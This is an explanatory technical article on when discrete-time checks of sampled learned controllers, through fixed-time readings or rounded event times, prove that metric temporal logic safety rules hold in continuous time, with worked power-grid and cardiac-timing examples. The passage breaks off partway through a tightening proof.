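# Sampling and metric temporal logic: when discrete-time checks of learned controllers guarantee continuous-time safety

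## Controllers that act at intervals and rules that hold at every instant

Sampling means observing a continuously changing quantity at separate moments, usually evenly spaced ones. Every controller that runs on a computer depends on it. The controller measures the machine or network it controls (the *plant*), computes an action, applies it, and repeats milliseconds or minutes later. Safety rules for the plant also apply between measurements. A limit on the load of a power line, for example, applies at every instant. Metric temporal logic (MTL) is a formal language for writing rules with time limits. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have worked out conditions under which checking the measurements alone can establish that such a rule also holds between them.

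Those conditions matter for learned controllers, also called policies. A policy's mapping from measurements to actions comes from training, often by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward), rather than being written by hand. Engineers can learn little by reading through a trained neural network, so confidence in a policy has to come largely from checks on how the plant behaves under it. Many of those checks use only the measurements.

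### The loop and the hold

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) describe the usual control loop in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. The plant's state x(t) changes in continuous time according to a differential equation. At each sampling instant t_k = kΔ, where Δ is the sampling period and k = 0, 1, 2, …, the policy π receives the reading x_k = x(t_k) and returns an action u_k = π(x_k). The action stays fixed until the next reading, so u(t) = u_k for t_k ≤ t < t_{k+1}. Control engineers call this a zero-order hold, or simply a hold.

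During the hold, the plant keeps moving and the policy cannot respond. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) describes how the state can leave the safe region after one reading and return before the next, even though the controller's safety condition holds at every sampled instant. Long sampling periods and fast plants make this more likely. Yun and colleagues therefore state their guarantees for the sequence of readings. To extend these guarantees to continuous time, they need a fast enough control rate and Lipschitz regularity, a bound on how sharply the plant's equations respond to a change in the state. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025) defines one kind of safe set for the sampling instants and a more demanding kind for all instants.

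*Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications* (Cheng, Venkataramanan et al., 2023) studies a power grid controlled by a policy that periodically reads the generation and consumption at each node, the load on each line, and the topology, meaning how the parts of the network are connected. The agent acts every five minutes, and its action may change the topology. Suppose the readings come at minutes 0, 5, 10 and 15, and a line is overloaded for a while.

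| Overload lasts from | True length | Minute 0 | Minute 5 | Minute 10 | Minute 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minute 6 to 9 | 3 min | clear | clear | clear | clear |
| minute 4 to 11 | 7 min | clear | overloaded | overloaded | clear |
| minute 0.5 to 14.5 | 14 min | clear | overloaded | overloaded | clear |

The three-minute overload appears in none of the readings. The other two produce identical readings, although one lasts twice as long as the other. If an unbroken overload appears in k consecutive readings with a clear reading on either side, it lasted at least (k − 1)Δ and less than (k + 1)Δ. The readings cannot establish that an overload was unbroken, because two short overloads, one around minute 5 and one around minute 10, would produce the same readings.

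### Writing the rules in symbols

Temporal logics start from propositions, statements about the plant that are true or false at a given moment. Let *oload* stand for "this line is overloaded". In the continuous-time version of MTL, a behaviour of the plant assigns to every real-valued time t the set of propositions true at t. More complex formulas then come from three operators, each with an interval I of allowed delays:

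- **G**_I p, "always": p holds at every instant t + d with d in I.
- **F**_I p, "eventually": p holds at some instant t + d with d in I.
- p **U**_I q, "until": q holds at some instant t + d with d in I, and p holds at every instant from t up to that one.

Until is the basic operator, and the other two can be defined from it. **F**_I q is the same as "true **U**_I q", and **G**_I p means that "not p" never occurs within I. An operator without a subscript covers all times from now on. Many papers write □ for **G** and ◇ for **F**. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) is a survey that focuses on signal temporal logic (STL), which is MTL with numerical comparisons such as "load ≤ 100" allowed inside the formula.

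Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the older and simpler language. Its formulas describe a sequence of positions (first reading, second reading, and so on) and contain no clock times. It has **G**, **F** and **U** without intervals, and in addition **X** p, "next", which holds at one position if p holds at the following one. Repeating **X** counts steps, so an engineer can still express a deadline. Bartocci and colleagues give the rule that each p is followed by q within two to three steps:

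**G**(p → (**XX** q ∨ **XXX** q))

Here → means "implies" and ∨ means "or". The operator **X** has no counterpart in continuous time, because no instant comes immediately after another.

Three rules will serve as examples throughout, with ¬ for "not":

1. *The overload rule*, **G**(oload → **F**_[0,κ] ¬oload). Whenever the line is overloaded, an instant without overload comes within κ minutes.
2. *The blackout rule*, **G** ¬blackout. No consumer ever goes without power while its demand is above zero.
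3. *The recovery rule*, **G**(disturbance → **F**_[0,T] recovered). Every disturbance leads to recovery within a time limit T.

The overload rule limits only each unbroken stretch of overload, so a line that is overloaded for nine minutes, dips below its limit for a second and is overloaded for another nine minutes satisfies the rule with κ = 10. A momentary return to normal likewise satisfies the recovery rule. This rule's form, often called bounded response, is also common outside power engineering. Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use it in *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* for a model of the heart, in which the ventricles must activate 180 to 240 milliseconds after the atria.

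The meaning of a formula can also depend on the kind of record it is checked against. Besides continuous signals and regular readings, there are logs that list events with their timestamps. *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic (Technical Report)* (2017) gives an extreme example, the formula **G**_[1,1] false, which means "exactly one time unit from now, a contradiction holds". No continuous signal can satisfy it, because there is always an instant one unit ahead. A log satisfies it if the next entry comes more than one unit later, because the log then contains no instant at which the contradiction would have to hold.

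### Sound checks and complete checks

A check of the readings is *sound* if every behaviour it passes keeps the continuous-time rule, and *complete* if it passes every behaviour that keeps the rule. Soundness is the property that matters for safety. A sound but incomplete check can be trusted when it passes a behaviour, but it also raises false alarms, which cost money and may make a policy look worse than it is.

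In the overload rule with κ = 10 minutes and Δ = 5 minutes, two sampling periods fit into κ, so the literal translation into LTL would require a clear reading at most two steps after any overloaded one. This check is unsound because it passes the 14-minute overload in the table, where the first overloaded reading is at minute 5 and the reading two steps later, at minute 15, is clear. A stricter version requires a clear reading by the next step, which forbids two overloaded readings in a row. Any overload longer than ten minutes covers at least two readings, so the stricter check rejects it. It also rejects the seven-minute overload, which the rule allows.

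No formula can avoid that false alarm if the check must be sound and uses only the readings. The 7-minute and 14-minute overloads give the same readings, so the check has to reject both. Cheng and colleagues tighten their overload rule in this way, and they acknowledge that the tightened rule rejects a safe case in which κ falls just short of four sampling periods.

The blackout rule is harder to check from readings. If the three-minute event in the table were a blackout, every reading would be clear, as on a day with no blackout. A formula strict enough to reject those readings would reject every possible behaviour. Knowledge of the plant can help, because if blackouts always last longer than Δ, at least one reading falls within each of them. This is an example of a minimum-duration condition, the assumption that a condition, once it changes, stays unchanged for at least a stated time. The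 recovery rule has both weaknesses. The readings may miss a brief disturbance, and one they catch may have begun almost a full sampling period earlier, so a deadline counted from the reading would come too late.

Some authors use "complete" in a slightly different sense, for a procedure that always reaches a verdict. The verification algorithm in Furia and Rossi's *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) is incomplete in this sense, because it can find that a property holds, find that it fails, or reach no conclusion. In one example, p switches from false to true once and then stays true, so if p holds now, it also holds one time unit from now. The algorithm reaches no conclusion about this property for any sampling period, however short. After Furia and Rossi rewrite the system and the property as equivalent formulas, the algorithm proves the property. An inconclusive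 answer may therefore reflect only how the formulas were written. The definite answers cover only signals that change slowly enough for the chosen sampling period.

### Three mismatches between a signal and its readings

Furia and Rossi trace the disagreement between continuous and sampled meanings of a formula to three causes.

The simplest difference is in the units. An MTL interval is measured in minutes or seconds, while a sequence of readings has only positions. If p must hold for the next 2 time units and the sampling period is 3/10 of a unit, the interval covers 2 ÷ (3/10) = 20/3 steps.

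That number is not whole, so it must be rounded, and the choice between 6 and 7 steps depends on what the check is supposed to prove. For a failed check to prove a fault, every signal that obeys the rule must pass, so "always" intervals must shrink and "eventually" intervals must grow. For a passed check to prove safety, the intervals must change in the opposite directions. Rounding everything to the nearest step gives neither guarantee. Roop and colleagues round every bound down. With their one-millisecond tick, the heart rule's 180 to 240 milliseconds become exactly 180 to 240 steps. With a 50-millisecond tick, rounding down would give steps 3 and 4, or 150 and 200 milliseconds, and a ventricular pulse seen at 150 milliseconds and over by 160 would pass although it came too early. Their proof excludes such a pulse by assuming that no signal changes within a tick.

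Some slack remains even when the sampling period divides the bounds evenly, because a sample does not show exactly when a change took place. Furia and Rossi take the sampled rule "p holds one or two steps from now", again with a period of 3/10. Scaled back into continuous time, the window would be 0.3 to 0.6 time units, but they can conclude only that p holds somewhere between 0 and 0.9, a window one sampling period wider at each end.

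The last mismatch arises when a signal changes too quickly for the readings to capture. Furia and Rossi give an example in which "p holds at some point between 2 and 5 time units from now" is true at every instant, yet p is false at every reading. Adjusting the time bounds doesn't fix this, so they exclude such signals from their theorems with a minimum-duration condition.

As Furia and Rossi point out, the Shannon sampling theorem does not strictly apply to true/false signals. The theorem guarantees exact reconstruction of a signal from its samples when the sampling period is shorter than 1/(2B), where B is the highest frequency in the signal. A true/false signal jumps each time it changes, and a jump contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so B is infinite.

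Roop and colleagues nevertheless call sampling at the Nyquist rate, at least twice the highest frequency, essential for sound discrete-time verification, because they hold that no relevant change can then occur unseen between two readings. That rate is not sufficient, even for the smooth physical quantity behind a proposition. ITU Recommendation BS.1770-5, the International Telecommunication Union's standard for measuring loudness and peak level, includes the case of a pure tone at a quarter of the sampling frequency, which is within the Nyquist limit. If the tone's peaks fall midway between samples, a meter that uses only the samples reads 3 decibels low. Every sample is then at about 71% of the true peak, so the tone would exceed a limit set at 80% of the peak in every half-cycle without any sample exceeding it. The standard's method reconstructs the waveform between the samples, at four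 times the original rate, before measuring the peak. The sampling theorem justifies this reconstruction, which is missing when raw readings are compared with a limit.

### Four activities that share a name

"Discrete-time check" can refer to any of four activities, and a pass means something different in each.

Monitoring a recorded trace means evaluating the formula on the log of a single run. The log may end before the formula is settled, so the monitor needs a convention for that case. Bartocci and colleagues treat "eventually" as false if the event has not happened by the end of the log, and "always" as true if nothing has violated it by then. A pass applies only to that run. *RTAMT* (2025), which describes a monitoring tool, distinguishes two interpretations of a log, as readings taken at a fixed period or as a signal that may change at any moment. Choosing the second does not recover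 events that occurred between log entries.

Verifying a model means using an algorithm to cover every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the plant. There is a strong practical reason to do this in discrete time, because no algorithm can decide for every MTL formula whether some continuous-time behaviour satisfies it. Such algorithms exist for discrete time, and Furia and Rossi note that efficient tools do too. For instance, Roop and colleagues translate their rules into LTL with numerical predicates and check them with SPIN, an established model checker. A pass covers all runs of the model at its ticks, but what happens between ticks depends on how the modeller built the model. *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems (Extended Version)* (2025) keeps some information about behaviour between ticks by dividing time into slices and recording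 which of four patterns each proposition follows within a slice.

To test a policy in simulation, engineers run it many times against a simulated plant and evaluate the formula on each run. According to Bartocci and colleagues, this is the common practice for systems with a physical part, for which they consider complete formal verification impossible, "if not meaningless". *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups methods that search for a failing run or estimate how often runs fail under "sampling-based failure analysis". "Sampling" there means drawing runs from the space of possible runs, not reading a plant at intervals. A test usually involves both, and adding runs improves only the estimate of how often runs fail. If each run records the line load every five minutes, a three-minute overload can fall between readings, however many runs there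 are.

*Blocking actions at runtime.* A shield sits between the policy and the plant. *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines it as a component that monitors the actions a controller proposes and overrides them where necessary to keep to a formal specification. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm computes the shield from the specification and a model of the environment, typically one that moves in discrete steps with known probabilities. Unlike monitoring, verification and testing, a shield can change the policy's actions, but only when the policy proposes one, once per sampling period. It cannot intervene during the hold that follows, so a shield built from an LTL rule enforces that rule only at the readings. If the rule is the literal translation of the overload limit, the shield does not prevent the 14-minute overload, just as the check did not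 detect it.

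## Proofs about rounding the times of events

Suppose a log records every event in a system's run but gives their times only in whole seconds. In *What good are digital clocks?*, Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli (1992) asked when a check at whole-number times is enough to determine whether a rule holds in real time. Their method, digitisation, rounds the events' real-valued times to whole clock ticks. It works for a large class of systems and rules, and most later techniques for replacing a continuous-time check with a discrete-time one build on it.

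### One threshold for the whole trace

A *timed trace* is a finite list of events with their times, (t₁, a₁), (t₂, a₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ), where the times are real numbers and never decrease. Two events may share a time, but the list still orders them.

Ouaknine and Worrell (2003), in *Revisiting Digitization, Robustness, and Decidability for Timed Automata*, define rounding with a threshold ε between 0 and 1. A time t goes down to the whole number below it if its fractional part is less than ε, and otherwise up to the whole number above it. Whole numbers stay where they are. The rounded time is written [t]_ε. A single threshold applies to every event in the trace, and different thresholds can produce different rounded traces. Chakravorty and Pandya (2003), in *Digitizing Interval Duration Logic*, use an example with state changes at times 0, 1.5, 4.35 and 5, which has three roundings:

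| Threshold ε | Rounded times |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.35 | 0, 2, 5, 5 |
| above 0.35, up to 0.5 | 0, 2, 4, 5 |
| above 0.5 | 0, 1, 4, 5 |

Because all events share the threshold, rounding never reverses the order of two events, although it can move them to the same tick. It also preserves whole-number limits on the time between events. Suppose one event comes at least c units after another, so t₂ ≥ t₁ + c for a whole number c. Rounding keeps the order, so [t₂]_ε ≥ [t₁ + c]_ε. Adding a whole number does not change a fractional part, so [t₁ + c]_ε = [t₁]_ε + c. The rounded gap is therefore also at least c. The same argument works for "at most c".

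A gap that is not a whole number rounds up under some thresholds and down under others, and Chakravorty and Pandya show that the errors average to zero over all thresholds. These results require all events to share the same threshold. If each event had its own, a gap of exactly 2, from 0.5 to 2.5, could shrink to 1 or grow to 3.

### The theorem and its proof

Let P be the set of all timed traces that a system can produce, and R the set of traces that a rule allows. The system obeys the rule if every trace in P is also in R. The theorem needs one property of each set:

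- P is *closed under digitisation* if, for every trace in P, all its roundings are in P as well.
- R is *closed under inverse digitisation* if every trace whose roundings are all in R is itself in R.

If both properties hold, then the system obeys the rule in real time exactly when every whole-number trace in P is in R. One direction is immediate, because a rule that allows all of the system's traces allows the whole-number ones among them. Ouaknine and Worrell prove the other direction in a few lines:

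1. Take any trace s in P, with arbitrary real times.
2. All roundings of s are in P, because P is closed under digitisation.
3. The roundings have whole-number times, so the integer-time check covers them. Since the check passed, they are all in R.
4. R is closed under inverse digitisation, so s is in R.

The integer-time check is therefore sound and complete for such a pair. A false alarm or missed violation can occur only if the system or the rule lacks the property required of it.

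### Two rules and a response at 2.5

Suppose a request arrives at time 0 and the only response comes at time 2.5. This trace violates the rule "response within 2". Rounding thresholds up to 0.5 move the response to time 3, which still violates the rule, while higher thresholds move it to time 2, which satisfies it. A system closed under digitisation can produce both rounded traces, so the integer-time check finds the violation.

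The response at 2.5 also breaks the rule "no response strictly between 2 and 3", but both roundings obey it, because 2 and 3 lie outside the forbidden interval. The integer-time check is therefore unsound for this rule. It would pass every system, since no whole number lies strictly between 2 and 3.

The rule is not closed under inverse digitisation because it contains an implicit "or". When there is exactly one response, the rule is equivalent to "the response comes by time 2, or at time 3 or later". Each half on its own is closed under inverse digitisation. The response at 2.5 breaks both halves, but rounding it down satisfies the first half and rounding it up satisfies the second.

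Ouaknine (2002), in *Digitisation and Full Abstraction for Dense-Time Model Checking*, states that the condition on rules essentially cannot be relaxed. For any rule that lacks it, some system closed under digitisation passes the integer-time check but still breaks the rule. One such system produces only a single trace that breaks the rule and all the roundings of that trace.

A finer clock sometimes helps. In half-units, the rule forbids responses strictly between 4 and 6, and the response at 2.5 falls on tick 5, so the check detects it. The rule in half-units is closed under inverse digitisation, because every forbidden time has 5 as one of its roundings. But Ouaknine also gives a rule that no change of units can fix. An event may occur up to three times, and if it occurs three times, at least two of the occurrences must be simultaneous. Occurrences at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 break this rule,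 but each rounds to 0 or 1, so at least two always fall on the same tick and the check misses the violation. With a finer clock, three occurrences closer together cause the same failure.

### Systems that qualify

Henzinger and colleagues proved that their reduction applies to timed transition systems, a model in which each possible step has a minimum and a maximum delay. Later work concentrated on *timed automata*, which are finite-state machines with clocks that all run at the same rate. A transition may reset clocks to zero, and it may require a clock x to satisfy a comparison with a whole number, such as x ≤ 5.

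If every comparison in the automaton is non-strict (≤ or ≥), its set of traces is closed under digitisation. This follows from the argument above about gaps, since a clock's value is the time since some earlier event. Strict comparisons can fail after rounding. For example, a transition that requires x < 2 may occur at x = 1.5, which some thresholds round to 2. Automata with only strict comparisons are suitable as rules, because their sets of traces are closed under inverse digitisation, as Ouaknine and Worrell show.

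They also show how to enlarge any timed automaton to one with only non-strict comparisons, so that every added trace is arbitrarily close to a trace of the original. Just replacing each < with ≤ and each > with ≥ can add traces that are not close to any original trace. For example, a transition that requires both x < 1 and x > 1 can never occur, but after the replacement it can occur at x = 1. If the enlarged automaton passes the check, the original also obeys the rule. The check can give false alarms, because an added trace may break the rule even when no original trace does.

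An algorithm can decide whether a given timed automaton is closed under digitisation. It compares the whole-number traces of the automaton with those of its enlarged version, and the automaton has the property exactly when the two sets agree. No algorithm can decide closure under inverse digitisation. Ouaknine and Worrell prove this by showing that such an algorithm would also settle whether a timed automaton accepts every possible trace, a question already known to be undecidable:

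- If the automaton lacks the property, it cannot accept every trace, because the set of all traces has the property.
- If the automaton has the property, the theorem reduces the question to whole-number traces, for which an algorithm exists.

An engineer can therefore test automatically whether a model qualifies as the system, but has to recognise a suitable rule by its form.

Ouaknine and Worrell tried to get around this with a "robust" interpretation, in which an automaton accepts a trace only if it also accepts traces all around it. Every automaton is then closed under inverse digitisation, but whether it accepts all whole-number traces becomes undecidable, so moving to integer time no longer makes the problem easier. They recommend writing explicit safety margins into the model instead.

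Timed CSP is a language for describing processes that communicate and wait. Ouaknine proved that every process in it is closed under digitisation if all delays are whole numbers or become whole after a change of units. The proof covers records of the events that a process refuses as well as those it performs, so it extends to rules that require an action to remain available.

Ouaknine applied the result to a model of a railway level crossing. A sensor detects each train 60 seconds before it reaches the road, the train needs 20 seconds to clear the road, and a car needs 10 seconds to cross. Cars obey a light that turns red when the sensor detects a train. FDR, a model checker for untimed processes, treated the passage of each time unit as an extra event. It confirmed that no collision occurs at whole-number times, and the theorem extends this to all real times.

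Merging events on one tick is a problem when their exact order matters. In *On Discretization of Delays in Timed Automata and Digital Circuits*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli (1998) studied circuits in which each gate's delay lies between two whole numbers. If a circuit has no feedback and its inputs change only once, a fine enough clock can reproduce every possible order of events. The tick has to be shorter than 1/n, where n is the largest number of events in any run. With feedback, three gates can behave in a way that no fixed tick can reproduce. Two of the gates swap the order in which they change each round. With a fixed tick, their changes would fall further behind the third gate's each round, until they no longer fitted between them. Rounding to whole numbers still works for such circuits if the rule tolerates ties.

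### Rules that qualify, and how to tighten the others

*A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics* (Misra, 2018) lists the main families of rules that are closed under inverse digitisation. One family contains rules that depend only on the order of states, not on clock times. The blackout rule belongs to this family, and rounding the time of a blackout cannot remove it from the trace. Two other families contain rules with time limits. The overload and recovery rules are bounded response rules, while "q does not occur for 10 minutes after p" is a bounded invariance rule. All three example rules are therefore closed under inverse digitisation if any time limits in them are whole numbers of ticks.

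A lower limit on the response time changes this. The heart rule has a window of 180 to 240 milliseconds. Suppose the atria activate at time 0 and the ventricles at 179.9 and 240.1 milliseconds, once too early and once too late. With a one-millisecond tick, thresholds up to 0.9 move the early activation to 180, and thresholds above 0.1 move the late one to 240. Every rounding therefore puts at least one ventricular activation in the permitted window, although the real trace has none there.

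Chakravorty and Pandya offer a way to recognise suitable rules and to repair others. Their logic describes a stretch of a run by its length and by the total time for which a condition holds during it. They define a stronger property: if a rule has it and allows at least one rounding of a trace, the rule also allows the original trace. Joining rules that have this property with "and" or "or" preserves it. For formulas that mention lengths but no total times, an engineer can establish the property from the text alone by counting the negations in front of each length comparison. The comparison must be strict (< or >) if the count is even and non-strict (≤ or ≥) if it is odd.

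When a formula fails this test, changing the comparisons that cause the failure gives a tightened rule that passes. For example, "an alarm is on whenever an overload has lasted more than ten minutes" fails, and the tightened version replaces "more than" with "at least". The test is sufficient but not necessary, since "no overload lasts more than ten minutes" also fails it but is closed under inverse digitisation in the ordinary sense.

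*A Sampling Approach to Analysis of Continuous Time Metric Temporal Logic* (Pandya, 2008) gives the corresponding changes for MTL. To make a pass conclusive, it removes the endpoints from "eventually" intervals and adds them to "always" intervals. The heart rule then requires an activation strictly between 180 and 240 milliseconds, which at whole milliseconds means 181 to 239. It rejects both roundings to the edge of the window, but also rejects a ventricular activation at exactly 180 or 240. Likewise, "no response strictly between 2 and 3" becomes "no response from 2 to 3 inclusive", and the integer-time check then rejects the response at 2.5.

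Rules about total time need a different argument. Chakravorty and Pandya's argument relies on rounding errors averaging zero. If the true total exceeds a limit, the rounded totals cannot all stay within it, because their average equals the true total. Their example is a rule that gas may leak for at most 5 seconds in total during any stretch of up to 60 seconds. A similar rule limiting a power line's total overload time in any half-hour would catch the two nine-minute overloads separated by a one-second dip, which the ordinary overload rule allows.

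### Faults that no digital clock can reveal

The theorem concerns all the traces of a model. Monitoring a single run is harder, because the monitor observes only the order of events and clock ticks. *Monitoring and Fault-Diagnosis with Digital Clocks* (Altisen, Cassez and Tripakis, 2006) describes a plant that emits a signal at time 1 or earlier when it is healthy, and later than time 1 after a fault. The monitor cannot observe the fault itself, but with a perfectly precise clock it could detect the fault from the time of the signal.

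No digital clock, however fast it ticks, lets the monitor always tell the faulty plant from the healthy one. The faulty plant may emit its signal after time 1 but before the clock's next tick, and the healthy plant may emit its signal at exactly time 1. In both cases the monitor can observe the same number of ticks before the signal and the same number after it. This is true even if the clock ticks at exactly time 1, because the monitor may receive that tick before the healthy plant's signal.

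Altisen and colleagues show that a monitor whose clock has period ε/2 can diagnose the fault if, whenever a healthy and a faulty run have the same sequence of visible events, at least one event differs in time by more than ε. (Here ε is a length of time, not a rounding threshold.) This condition is not necessary, because if the healthy signal always came strictly before time 1, a single tick at exactly time 1 would separate the two cases. An algorithm can decide whether a monitor with a given clock can diagnose the fault, but Altisen and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can decide if any suitable clock exists.

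### Rounded events and missed events

The three overloads from the earlier table show how rounding differs from sampling. Suppose a log records when each overload starts and ends. Let one tick be five minutes, so the limit of κ = 10 minutes is two ticks.

| Overload lasts from | Start and end in ticks | Possible rounded lengths | Five-minute readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| minute 6 to 9 | 1.2 and 1.8 | 0 or 1 | no overload |
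| minute 4 to 11 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 1 or 2 | overloaded at minutes 5 and 10 |
| minute 0.5 to 14.5 | 0.1 and 2.9 | 2 or 3 | overloaded at minutes 5 and 10 |

An integer-time check that covers all roundings accepts the 7-minute overload but rejects the 14-minute one, because one of its roundings has length 3. No check of the readings can distinguish these two overloads. The 3-minute overload may round to length 0, but its start and end both stay in the trace in the right order.

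The check must cover every possible rounding of the event times. A model closed under digitisation includes all of these roundings, but a single log records only one. For example, a clock that always rounds down would record the 14-minute overload as lasting from tick 0 to tick 2, which is exactly the limit. An engineer who checks one such log therefore has to allow for an error of up to one tick in each duration.

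The bigger obstacle for learned controllers is that digitisation assumes a complete record. In *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, Henzinger (1991) describes a run as a series of snapshots that may occur at any real time. The digital clock affects only the time written on each snapshot. Henzinger requires the series to be "state-complete", meaning that it shows every state the system passes through. A policy that reads the plant at fixed intervals has no such record. If an overload begins and ends between two readings, there is no event to round, so more precise timestamps do not help. In the level-crossing model, the equivalent failure would be a train that the sensor never detects.

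Pandya's method has the same requirement, even though it includes a step called sampling, because its sampling points include the start of every new phase of the signal as well as points at regular intervals. Sampling can change the distance between two points by almost one unit, so the method has to tighten the time bounds before digitisation tightens them again. "Eventually, between 2 and 4 units from now" first becomes "exactly 3 units from now", and digitisation then leaves no permitted time. Doubling the resolution turns the original interval into 4 to 8, which sampling reduces to 5 to 7 and digitisation reduces to tick 6 alone. In a gas-burner example, one inconclusive case became provable when Pandya doubled all the constants.

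Sampling-invariance theorems start from readings at fixed times and cover a different set of rules from digitisation theorems. Digitisation can still be useful where separate equipment records every crossing of a limit, regardless of the policy's sampling period.

### A physical plant under a neural policy

Even with a complete record, the plant would have to be closed under digitisation. The systems known to meet this condition are described by delays between discrete events, and Henzinger's thesis treats continuous processes only through discrete approximations. A plant governed by a differential equation will usually fail the condition. Suppose that, after a switching action, the temperature x of a line follows dx/dt = 2 − x from x = 0, with a limit at x = 1. The solution is x(t) = 2(1 − e^(−t)), so the temperature crosses the limit at t = ln 2, about 0.69. Closure under digitisation would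 require runs in which the crossing happens at time 0 and at time 1, neither of which the equation allows.

Rounding the time of a crossing may also give a trace that the plant and policy together cannot produce. Moving the crossing changes the temperature at the next reading, and a neural network policy may respond to the new reading with a different action, but the rounded trace still contains the original action.

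An engineer can work around both problems by replacing the plant with a more permissive model. In the example, a timed automaton could allow the crossing at any time from 0 to 1 after the action, or from 6 to 7 if the unit is a tenth as long. These comparisons are non-strict, so the automaton is closed under digitisation. If it includes every run of the real plant under the policy, then a pass for the automaton is also valid for the plant. To prove this inclusion, the engineer needs proven bounds on the crossing time from every state in which the policy might take that action. The engineer must derive these bounds by analysing the differential equation and the network, and loose bounds will lead to false alarms.

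The theorem directly fits the timer in a protective relay, which opens a circuit breaker when an abnormal current lasts long enough. The timer closely resembles a delay element that Asarin and colleagues use for circuits. That element ignores a change that lasts less than a lower limit l, may or may not pass on one that lasts between l and an upper limit u, and must pass on one that lasts u or longer.

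Suppose the timer trips the breaker 95 to 105 milliseconds after the abnormal current begins, unless the current returns to normal first. A timed automaton can model this with one clock x, which resets to zero when the abnormal current begins. A return to normal cancels the countdown, and a trip requires 95 ≤ x ≤ 105. The automaton cannot wait past x = 105 while the current remains abnormal. With one-millisecond ticks, all bounds are whole numbers and all comparisons are non-strict, so the model is closed under digitisation. An integer-time check then decides whether rules such as "the breaker never trips within 90 milliseconds of the start" hold. The guarantee begins when the relay registers the abnormal current. A digital relay samples its input, so the timer never starts if the current becomes abnormal and recovers between two samples.

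## Proofs about signals read at fixed times

Between 2006 and 2010, Furia and Rossi developed a theory that works from readings taken at fixed times instead of the complete event log that digitisation requires. For each rule in a large class of MTL rules, the theory gives a discrete-time rule to check against the readings. If the readings satisfy that rule, the original rule holds at every instant, provided that conditions such as "overloaded" do not change too quickly for the sampling period.

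### The minimum-duration condition

Furia and Rossi describe a plant's behaviour by the set b(t) of propositions that are true at each real time t. In what they call *canonical sampling*, reading number k is b(z + kΔ), where z is the time of reading 0. This idealisation assumes exact readings at perfectly even intervals of Δ, but the results hold for every z, so the readings can start at any time.

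The minimum-duration condition limits how quickly b may change relative to the sampling period. If time is divided into the longest possible stretches over which b stays constant, every stretch must contain a closed interval (one that includes both its endpoints) of length Δ. Furia and Rossi call behaviours that meet this condition *non-Berkeley*, after the philosopher George Berkeley, who argued against infinitesimals.

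The theory relies on two consequences:

- Every stretch contains at least one reading, because a closed interval of length Δ cannot fit between two readings that are Δ apart.
- If two consecutive readings are identical, nothing changed between them. A change and a change back would need a whole stretch strictly between the two readings.

Instantaneous events violate the condition whatever the sampling period. An engineer therefore has to use a proposition that stays true for some time, such as "the breaker is open", rather than one that is true only at a single instant, such as "the breaker trips now".

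The condition applies jointly to all the propositions in a rule. Suppose lines A and B each change state only every few hours, but A becomes overloaded at 12:07:00 and B at 12:07:03. A is overloaded while B is clear for only three seconds, so the pair breaks the condition for any sampling period longer than that. The condition is this strict because a rule may be about the combination, such as "whenever A is overloaded while B is clear, a warning appears within ten minutes". Readings at 12:05 and 12:10 would not show that this rule applied. For a rule that mentions only line A, the condition depends only on how quickly A changes, so an engineer who has a separate limit for each line should check each limit as a separate rule.

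Readings alone cannot show that a plant breaks the condition. Furia, Pradella and Rossi (2007) point out in *Dense-Time MTL Verification Through Sampling* that every possible sequence of readings, even one in which a proposition flips at every reading, could have come from a behaviour slow enough to meet the condition. Evidence that a plant meets it has to come from knowledge of the plant or from faster instruments.

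### Sampling invariance

The main theorem covers *flat* rules, in which no temporal operator is nested inside another. The overload rule, **G**(oload → **F**_[0,κ] ¬oload), nests **F** inside **G**, but the outer **G** can be dropped because Furia and Rossi already require every formula to hold at all instants. The remaining formula is flat. The same convention makes the blackout and recovery rules flat, along with most other rules that set a deadline for a response or forbid something for a fixed time.

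A rule can carry over between continuous time and readings in two directions:

- A continuous-time rule is *closed under sampling* if, whenever a slow behaviour satisfies it, the readings satisfy a discrete-time version with adjusted time bounds.
- A discrete-time rule is *closed under inverse sampling* if, whenever a sequence of readings satisfies it, every slow behaviour with those readings satisfies a continuous-time version with adjusted bounds.

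Furia and Rossi prove that all flat MTL rules have a property they call *sampling invariance*. A safety check depends on closure under inverse sampling, which makes a pass conclusive, while closure under sampling makes a failure conclusive.

### How much to tighten a rule

An engineer usually starts with a continuous-time rule and needs to know what to check at the readings. Furia, Pradella and Rossi give two translations of such a rule in *Automated Verification of Dense-Time MTL Specifications via Discrete-Time Approximation*. They call the tightened one the over-approximation and the loosened one the under-approximation, although the over-approximation allows fewer behaviours.

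| Continuous-time rule | Tightened: a pass proves the rule | Loosened: a failure disproves it |
|---|---|---|
| p | p | p |
| **F**_[l,u] p | **F**_[l/Δ+1, u/Δ−1] p | **F**_[l/Δ, u/Δ] p |
| **G**_[l,u] p | **G**_[l/Δ−1, u/Δ+1] p | **G**_[l/Δ, u/Δ] p |
| p **U**_[l,u] q | p **U**_[l/Δ+1, u/Δ−1] q, with p still true when q holds | p **U**_[l/Δ, u/Δ] q |

Tightening leaves "and" and "or" unchanged, shortens each "eventually" interval by one sampling period at each end, and lengthens each "always" interval by the same amount at each end. To see why, consider the rule p → **F**_[l,u] q, which means "whenever p holds, q holds at some time between l and u later", and suppose the readings satisfy its tightened version.

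1. Let t be any instant at which p holds. Since p lasts at least Δ, it also holds at some reading no more than Δ before or after t.
2. Counted from that reading, the tightened rule guarantees a reading with q between l + Δ and u − Δ later.
3. Counting from t instead changes the delay by at most Δ, so the delay lies between l and u.

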